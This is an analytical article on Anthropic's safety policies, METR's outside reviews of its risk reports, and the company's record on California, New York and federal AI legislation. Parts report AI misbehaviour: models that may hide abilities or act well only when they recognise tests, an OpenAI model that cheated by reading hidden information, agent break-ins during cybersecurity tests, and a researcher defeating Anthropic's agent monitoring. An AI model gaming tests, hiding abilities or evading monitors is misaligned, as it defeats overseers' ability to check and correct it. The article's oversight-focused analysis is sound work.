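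In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years' gains into one, or 81-fold. In July the company clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace, regardless of what the pace would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year but AI tools kept it at ninefold, AI would account for half of the year's progress, since ninefold equals two years of threefold gains, yet the model would not count as highly capable on this test. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend is weak evidence of that. The clarification still postpones every duty that depends on a model being classed as highly capable.

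The same version reduced the number of staff entitled to an unredacted Risk Report, as the company grew and wanted to protect sensitive details. It also required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts the public version. According to its log, Anthropic had already done this in its previous report.

### Goals and voluntary delays in place of a binding rule

Anthropic's claim that public goals can push it as hard as binding rules did is testable, and the early results are mixed. By April it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, a goal it set in February, but this is weak evidence because starting a project is much easier than finishing one. A better test is its goal of finding flaws in its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows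 that the company was only moderately confident of meeting this target by January 2027, and that it declared success on 6 October 2026, based on its own comparison. It then added a framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and postponed the early training of its next model from that month to January. Its critics had assumed it would no longer take such steps. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

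Anthropic therefore slowed down alone nine months after saying that it could not commit to doing so. This counts against the view that the rewrite showed the company was unwilling to make sacrifices. It also supports Zvi's point about trust, because no rule obliged the company to delay and outsiders could not have predicted when it would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which leaves the decision to the company's own judgment. Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standard Anthropic asks others to race towards is "still woefully inadequate".

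### The frontier compliance framework

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and the state can penalize a company that breaks its own framework. Anthropic chose to meet this requirement with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, though many people assume the RSP has legal force. Anthropic says the RSP should cover only its most important measures against catastrophe.

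Calvin objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker alternative of this kind. His main complaint was that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model in-house for months before releasing it. During that time the model may write code, conduct experiments and help train its successor, and filters on the public product would not help if it sabotaged that work.

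The RSP does cover internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier ones. But the commitment is voluntary, and the company can amend it. The forum user who compared Anthropic with OpenAI had singled out Anthropic's treatment of internal models for praise, yet that treatment is missing from the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic, like every developer covered by the law, has an obvious reason to promise less where a regulator can punish it.

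According to Zvi's summary, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten RSP as necessary for flexibility. That is a sensible defence of a voluntary policy in a fast-moving field, but a weaker defence of leaving internal use out of the enforceable document, since Anthropic could have included a general duty there and left the details to the RSP. In November Amodei asked for legislation requiring stronger risk assessments that cover models used inside the major labs. Such a law would impose on every developer the kind of duty that Calvin had found missing from Anthropic's framework.

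## The outside evaluators who check Anthropic's models

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic's own assessments, so a lot depends on the few outsiders it allows to check them. The most important is METR, which grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, a research group. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

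### What a review consists of

In an outside review, a company gives an evaluator some mix of documents, internal data, models to test and staff to interview, and the evaluator publishes a judgement on the company's claims. The two sides first agree on what the evaluator will see and what the company may remove from the published text. METR worked with Anthropic under at least four sets of terms in 2026. The first covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The others covered only Anthropic.

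| Arrangement in 2026 | What METR received | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment of four companies, February to March | Internal models to test and non-public evidence | Could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
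| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August to October | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted a lot |
| Embedded evaluators, from October | Laptops, offices and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, but has no veto |

A veto is the most worrying of these powers, because readers never learn of a review that a company has blocked. Redaction does less harm if the evaluator may say that something is missing. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They said they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

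METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, which makes it more independent in one respect than an accounting firm, which is paid by the companies it audits. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally charge for. The access matters more, because a lab that dislikes a review could refuse the next one. This gives METR a reason to be polite to every lab, including OpenAI, whoever METR's donors are.

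### The reviews before autumn 2026

Anthropic first tried this kind of review in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Holden Karnofsky was one of the four authors. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A METR staff member wrote on a forum that Anthropic's report was the most rigorous document of its kind. Readers who suspect METR of gentleness could point to this praise, though few companies had published anything to compare the report with.

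METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but should have done more analysis in places. Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR published reviews of both versions and an appendix on how they differed.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher could defeat the monitoring with modest effort, but that METR thought current models would find this very hard.

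METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in May. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6, or by any of its weaker models, was very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, but kept the objection. METR was criticizing the argument and had not found the models to be dangerous, but this was still blunt criticism of a company whose cooperation it needed.

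### Questionable methods, low risk

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The report raised the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, and said he would at least ask for one next time. METR still reviewed two sections of the report.

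The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably contain much of the harm from the remaining misalignment. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed and might recognize tests more often than it believed. A model that recognizes a test can behave well during it, which would weaken the evidence for several of these claims.

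Zvi summed up METR's October review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can doubt a method and still accept its conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's own report. They could check the reasoning independently but had to take the facts from Anthropic, so their agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence than it looks.

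METR had far more information in November. Its staff spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR supported this with a separate study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff rated their tools much more highly, and users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

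The estimate of 1.9 has a wide margin, so it is debatable whether Anthropic has reached the doubling on which its duties to delay largely depend. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not one of the investigators, thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted some disagreement within METR's team.

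Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to the RSP. He didn't say in that post whether it had crossed the threshold.

He was more forthcoming about the missing evidence. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had withheld the causes of the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones.

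METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

METR's reviews also covered only part of the Risk Report. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months. METR's autumn reviews covered misalignment and automated research, so its general agreement that risk was low does not extend to that lapse.

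### The embedded evaluators

In October, Anthropic acted on Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators by giving six METR researchers the access described in the table. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that staff should share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

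METR was the only evaluator on the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. On the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators must be independent of Anthropic and may not, for example, own its shares or receive its funding. Anthropic had also contacted Accenture, Faculty and Hugging Face.

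Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, and he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also have legal authority, while METR's researchers are there because Anthropic invited them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

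METR's autumn publications do not show how well embedded evaluation works, so outsiders know much more about its terms than its results. The October reviewers began before Anthropic announced the new terms and did not have the access those terms provide. McCandlish said that the November work also began well before the embedded program and was separate from it. METR conducted its eight-week inquiry into the break-ins under another agreement, which Anthropic had signed by the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September.

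### Kevin Bass's allegation

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depended on Anthropic's success. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps fund two METR supporters, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. Bass called for a congressional investigation, and his post drew nearly five million views. Protos did not vouch for the claim, and some of its links are weaker than others.

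Moskovitz has said that his and his wife's Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation" and that he does not benefit from them personally. Forbes estimated that the donated shares amount to no more than 0.8% of the company.

**The foundation's tax filing does not show whether the foundation holds the Anthropic shares.** Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available filing. The filing lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic does not appear by name. Moskovitz's words are better evidence for this link, though he did not name the foundation.

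**The grants are harder to trace.** Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, its founding partner, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to his organization. Protos found two awards in Coefficient Giving's online archive, worth $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass also accused of serving Anthropic's interests. Protos cited no award to METR.

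METR did announce $71 million of new commitments over six months. Protos did not identify the donors, though the allegation depends on who they are. It also described the sum as $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will keep attracting commitments at the same rate.

Even if Moskovitz and Tuna provided some of the $71 million, it probably didn't come from selling Anthropic shares. METR announced the commitments before Anthropic went public, when large holdings were hard to sell. This doesn't rule out a weaker version of the theory, in which METR's donors would have more to give if Anthropic prospered, and METR would know it.

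METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", according to its conflict policy as quoted by Protos. Bass alleged an indirect connection, so his charge doesn't depend on METR having been paid for such assessments. Broad and independent funding is an aim, and METR could show how far it has met it by publishing each donor's share of its budget. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. If so, losing one donor would probably hurt it less than losing access to a lab.

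### What a biased evaluator would have written

In its May review, METR rejected Anthropic's reasoning on a central question and gained nothing obvious by doing so. This does not fit well with the idea that METR was protecting the value of Anthropic's shares, since an evaluator doing that would presumably accept the company's arguments, keep its objections small and avoid bad news before the IPO.

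The November findings are a weaker test, because investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Still, METR published them two weeks before the shares began trading, and they embarrassed a chief executive who was calling for a slower pace.

An evaluator could also show bias more subtly, by criticizing Anthropic's method but endorsing its conclusion, which is what most people remember. METR's two autumn reviews follow this pattern. But an honest evaluator would write the same thing if Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk and its arguments were poor, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

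METR's treatment of OpenAI is a useful comparison, though METR has mostly done different work on OpenAI than on Anthropic. In October 2026, its website listed seven evaluations devoted to OpenAI's models and three to Anthropic's. It also listed three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but only one review of OpenAI's methods, for the openly released gpt-oss. METR's own tests can catch a model misbehaving, as they did when an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated by reading hidden information, while its reviews of a company's written case are more likely to find gaps in the argument. A reader could easily mistake this difference for greater harshness toward OpenAI.

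The joint assessment of four companies avoids this problem because METR examined them all over the same month. However, METR said it wrote a private report for each company and organized its public findings by the ways AI agents might cause harm. Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing how METR judged Anthropic and OpenAI.

The closest comparison is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins of 2026. On 26 August, METR published its investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July, but METR did not start investigating them until September. The delay could reflect favouritism, but METR is small, had just finished the OpenAI case, and had four separate Anthropic incidents to investigate. Both sets of break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests and METR examined both,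 so its conclusions are better evidence of any favouritism than its speed.

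## Anthropic's positions on state AI laws, 2024 to 2025

METR can examine Anthropic's models only with the company's permission. In 2024 California came close to requiring outside audits of frontier developers through SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Anthropic was one of the companies that proposed changes to it. The advocacy groups Encode Justice (now Encode AI), Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill. The Action Fund's sister nonprofit complained in 2026 that safety groups rarely criticize Anthropic.

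### What SB 1047 required and what Anthropic wanted removed

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that developers would have to set up safety governance before training such a model, then assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the process. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to check who their customers were, and staff who reported dangers would get legal protection.

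The attorney general could sue a developer whose precautions fell short even if no harm had occurred. This power, known as pre-harm enforcement, became the main point of dispute.

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made every change it listed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result, so the sponsors could make most of the changes and might still not gain its support.

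Anthropic accepted that AI companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and that applying it to a first product launch had still uncovered many ambiguities. Three months later the company loosened the RSP for similar reasons.

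Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would publish a safety plan of its own design. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer shared liability, including when someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to try to prevent misuse because they can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

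Google's formal position that summer was to oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and Meta had "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's position, "support if amended", was formally close to Google's. Local News Matters reported that Google had told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta's Rob Sherman complained that it was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic made much the same argument about untested precautions, but it also published the exact changes that would win its support.

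### How safety advocates received the July letter

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator. He compared the company's deterrence plan to banning the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. He also accused it of a "cynical procedural move", because its amendments touched on other committees' work and could give those committees another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the existing text could hurt American competitiveness and that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Jaan Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic, co-founded Tegmark's institute, but this did not prevent Tegmark from making one of the harshest public attacks on the letter.

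One forum user argued that liability alone would not be enough. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. It cannot pay for a $400 billion disaster, and once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, a larger disaster adds nothing to its losses, even though it does far more harm to everyone else. The user pointed out that nuclear plants can face penalties for unsafe practices even if no accident follows.

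Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risk partly addresses this objection. But officials would have had to recognize the danger in time, and Anthropic also wanted to abolish the office that would have studied it.

Another forum user reviewed each proposed change and found some sensible, such as removing a requirement that AI and cloud companies charge uniform prices, since pricing has little to do with catastrophes. The user was unsure whether the original bill would do more good than harm, but thought it odd that a company worried about irreversible disaster would want to narrow whistleblower protections. Anthropic said its wording would not limit the protections already in California's labour law.

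Wiener was much friendlier. The Nation (2024) reported that he appreciated the detailed feedback and that his team felt positive about the "bulk" of the proposals, though he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. The sponsor's approval of most of the proposals counts against the criticism that Anthropic weakened the bill. But he needed votes, so he also had good reason to speak warmly of the only leading AI company that might support it.

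### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, published a summary of the changes, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results described in that summary and in Anthropic's next letter.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
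|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before a catastrophe to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent danger | Fines only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk, but audits and court orders remained |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when courts judge a developer's care | Included |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
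| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing clusters | Kept |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Lighter duties for contractors, with little other change |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Still 72 hours |

Anthropic called the result "halfway" between the original bill and its own version. Zvi checked the same list and estimated that the company got at least 75% of what it asked for, weighted by importance. The sponsors arguably went further on fines than Anthropic had asked, since its own proposal would have allowed penalties for a false statement before any danger arose. The audits and court orders are harder to weigh, because they were the main remaining ways to act before a disaster.

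Anthropic helped weaken the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But Calvin attributed the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers in general, and credited startups and larger companies with getting the pricing rule removed.

The sponsors' behavior suggests they did not think their bill had been gutted. When the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 at the end of August, Calvin said that "we will be safer with SB 1047", and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the vote a landmark, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Sponsors rarely call their own bill weak just before the final vote, but these sponsors could have dropped theirs if they thought it was worthless.

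### The letter to Governor Newsom

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic praised the bill for requiring companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, and for linking those plans to liability, but worried that auditors or the attorney general might overreach. Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years and that Congress would probably not act in time. He also blamed the bill's sponsors for some of the opposition, saying they had taken too long to recognize the burdens the bill might impose.

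OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE" the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI also wanted regulation of frontier models to come from the federal government. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". Zvi noted that OpenAI was backing another California bill at the time, on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to every state AI law.

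People in the AI safety community were pleased with Anthropic, often because it compared well with other AI companies. Hendrycks said that the company had carefully explained the bill's importance, urgency and feasibility. Another supporter thought the letter made OpenAI and Meta look less cautious. One forum reader suspected that conflicts of interest had kept Anthropic from endorsing the bill, but still called the letter thoughtful and helpful. The reader also thought it deserved some praise for being much better than OpenAI's.

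Others were less impressed. One found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's warning of catastrophe within three years with its opposition to enforcement before harm occurs. Another hoped that the letter did not reflect Anthropic's real priorities, because it discussed only misuse by people and not the danger of AI systems escaping control. Zvi thanked Anthropic and called the letter excellent, but wrote, "I wish we had a version of Anthropic where this letter was instead disappointing."

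Anthropic also drew criticism for the letter. One prominent opponent of the bill called for a boycott, and the investor Garry Tan warned that business customers would notice how "decelerationist" the company was.

Jack Clark said publicly that Anthropic's August letter on SB 1047 was not an endorsement. Advocacy groups advise people who write to California's governor to put "support" or "oppose" in the subject line, since staff sort letters that way. The subject line of Anthropic's July letter included "support if amended", but the August subject line named only the bill and its author. A forum user who learned of this custom later concluded that the company had not supported the bill. This is technically right, though the body of the August letter assessed the bill mostly favourably.

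### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Anthropic had raised neither objection, and had defended the focus on large developers. Newsom wanted "proactive guardrails", whereas Anthropic had spent the summer arguing against most enforcement before harm. He and Amodei both wrote that methods of reducing the risk were evolving rapidly, but this argument was common and does not show that Anthropic influenced him.

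The blogger Scott Alexander interviewed anonymous supporters of the bill for Astral Codex Ten. He attributed its defeat mainly to wealthy technology investors to whom Newsom owed favours, especially Ron Conway, who had raised money to help him survive a recall election. If that is right, a full endorsement from Anthropic might not have changed the outcome. But Alexander's sources were on the losing side and had no direct knowledge of the governor's deliberations.

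In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener and the three sponsors all condemned the veto. Wiener said the large labs had made "admirable commitments" but voluntary promises were not enforceable. None of the four blamed Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that they were satisfied with the company, because they meant to try again the next year and would want its help.

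Mikhail Samin later alleged that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill and had moderated its position only because its staff objected. A defender of the company replied that it had tried to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. The veto of the weaker version makes the stronger one look less likely to have become law, but does not settle the question. The defender's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's final letter, which did not ask the governor to sign the bill, as a company trying to get it into law normally would.

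### The moratorium and the transparency proposal

In 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's tax bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz reported. He argued that AI could change the world within two years, and that a ban without a federal plan would leave the public with no state or federal protection. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard.

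Anthropic's position differed from that of its rivals OpenAI and Google, which had both asked the White House in March for federal action to override state rules on frontier AI. OpenAI had proposed replacing those rules with a voluntary partnership with the government. Like Anthropic, safety groups opposed the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1.

Amodei wrote that state rules should focus narrowly on transparency and avoid being too prescriptive. In July Anthropic proposed a national framework along the same lines, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test summaries and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Two years earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate for much more, including compulsory testing and audits during training. Opposing a ban on state laws is compatible with wanting federal law to override them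 later, and in 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would do so.

### Jack Clark and New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the same month as Amodei's article. The bill would require large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Clark objected that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

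Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, called parts of Clark's comments misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing power for frontier training, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. The deadline for reporting incidents matched one that New York's financial firms already had to meet for cyberattacks, and the first report could be short. Bores also said Clark had left out the dangers that Anthropic usually stresses.

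Bores had the stronger argument in this exchange. Clark could have meant companies smaller than Google, but most readers would have pictured a startup, and lobbyists against the bill were already describing it as a burden on startups. Anthropic had noted in 2024 that a similar threshold in SB 1047 would largely exempt smaller players. Clark's point about large fines for small breaches was more defensible, because it concerned how courts might use their discretion.

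When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, both welcomed it. By then, Anthropic no longer supported the law more than OpenAI did.

### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called it the "watered-down successor" of SB 1047. The new bill required published safety plans, made the largest companies report the most serious incidents, and protected whistleblowers at the leading labs, according to *What They Are Saying* from Wiener's office. It dropped SB 1047's compulsory outside audits and the clause holding companies liable for catastrophes.

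Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, about a week before the legislature's deadline. Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI cited the same preference in 2024 to justify opposing SB 1047. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, again wrote to Newsom to argue against separate state rules. Google and Meta did not endorse the bill.

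Anthropic's endorsement was helpful but did not take much courage. An earlier version of the bill had already passed the state Senate 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and the governor's advisers had recommended the approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after his veto.

### Whether comparison with rivals lowered the bar

Anthropic earned much of its praise. It opposed the moratorium while OpenAI and Google wanted federal action against state rules, and it endorsed SB 53 when the other large developers would not. Its August 2024 letter was far more useful to Wiener than OpenAI's. The exception is the RAISE Act. Clark repeated an argument popular with the bill's opponents, and the bill's sponsor rebuked him for it.

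The response to Elon Musk, who owns the frontier lab xAI, helps test whether friendship explains the praise. Five days after Anthropic's letter, Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a plainer statement of support than Anthropic's. He had a much worse relationship with many safety people than Anthropic did, but Alexander said Musk's was the endorsement he was most excited about, and Zvi praised him for accepting the social consequences. Musk also had ties to the bill's sponsors, since Hendrycks advised xAI on safety. Still, the reception suggests that advocates would have welcomed support from almost any leading developer that broke with the industry.

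That welcome reduced the pressure on Anthropic to endorse SB 1047. Alexander wrote that the company "ultimately came out in support" of the bill, which is more than Anthropic claimed. People also praised Anthropic's letter for stating the dangers clearly, though it did not ask the governor to sign the bill. The comparison with OpenAI made a qualified assessment feel like an endorsement. Musk benefited from the same low expectations, so this is evidence of gentle scrutiny but not of a double standard in Anthropic's favour.

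Anthropic publicly set a higher bar than its rivals did. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei called it essential to give companies incentives to make their safety plans effective, because otherwise they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 made the plans enforceable but left most of their content to the companies. After the veto, safety groups had reason to accept this because they could not get more, and they could hardly attack Anthropic for backing a bill they also wanted. Two years after Amodei's letter, Calvin complained that the document Anthropic had written to comply with SB 53 was weak.

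## The draft federal bill of 2026 and the backlash

Anthropic opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because Congress had no federal plan to replace them. In June 2026 it proposed a federal plan in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. Amodei argued in an accompanying essay that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make safety testing mandatory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. When a bill based on the framework leaked four months later, the AI safety community complained that it was too weak.

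### The June framework

In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days.

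An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the unredacted risk report and publish its own review. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that licences and pooled funding could help keep them independent.

Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and offered lawmakers several options. An agency could ban further releases if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first. If a catastrophe was imminent, they could let the agency act immediately and have a court decide afterwards.

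Anthropic was firmer about state laws. It wrote that Congress should not override them without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wrote, Congress should override them only in areas it had explicitly taken over, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

Two days after Amodei's essay, the government halted two of Anthropic's models by another route, export controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions cut off access on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them. Several critics later saw this experience as a reason for the draft bill.

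### What the draft would do

Politico revealed the bill on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text. The bill's closest rival was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting another bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027.

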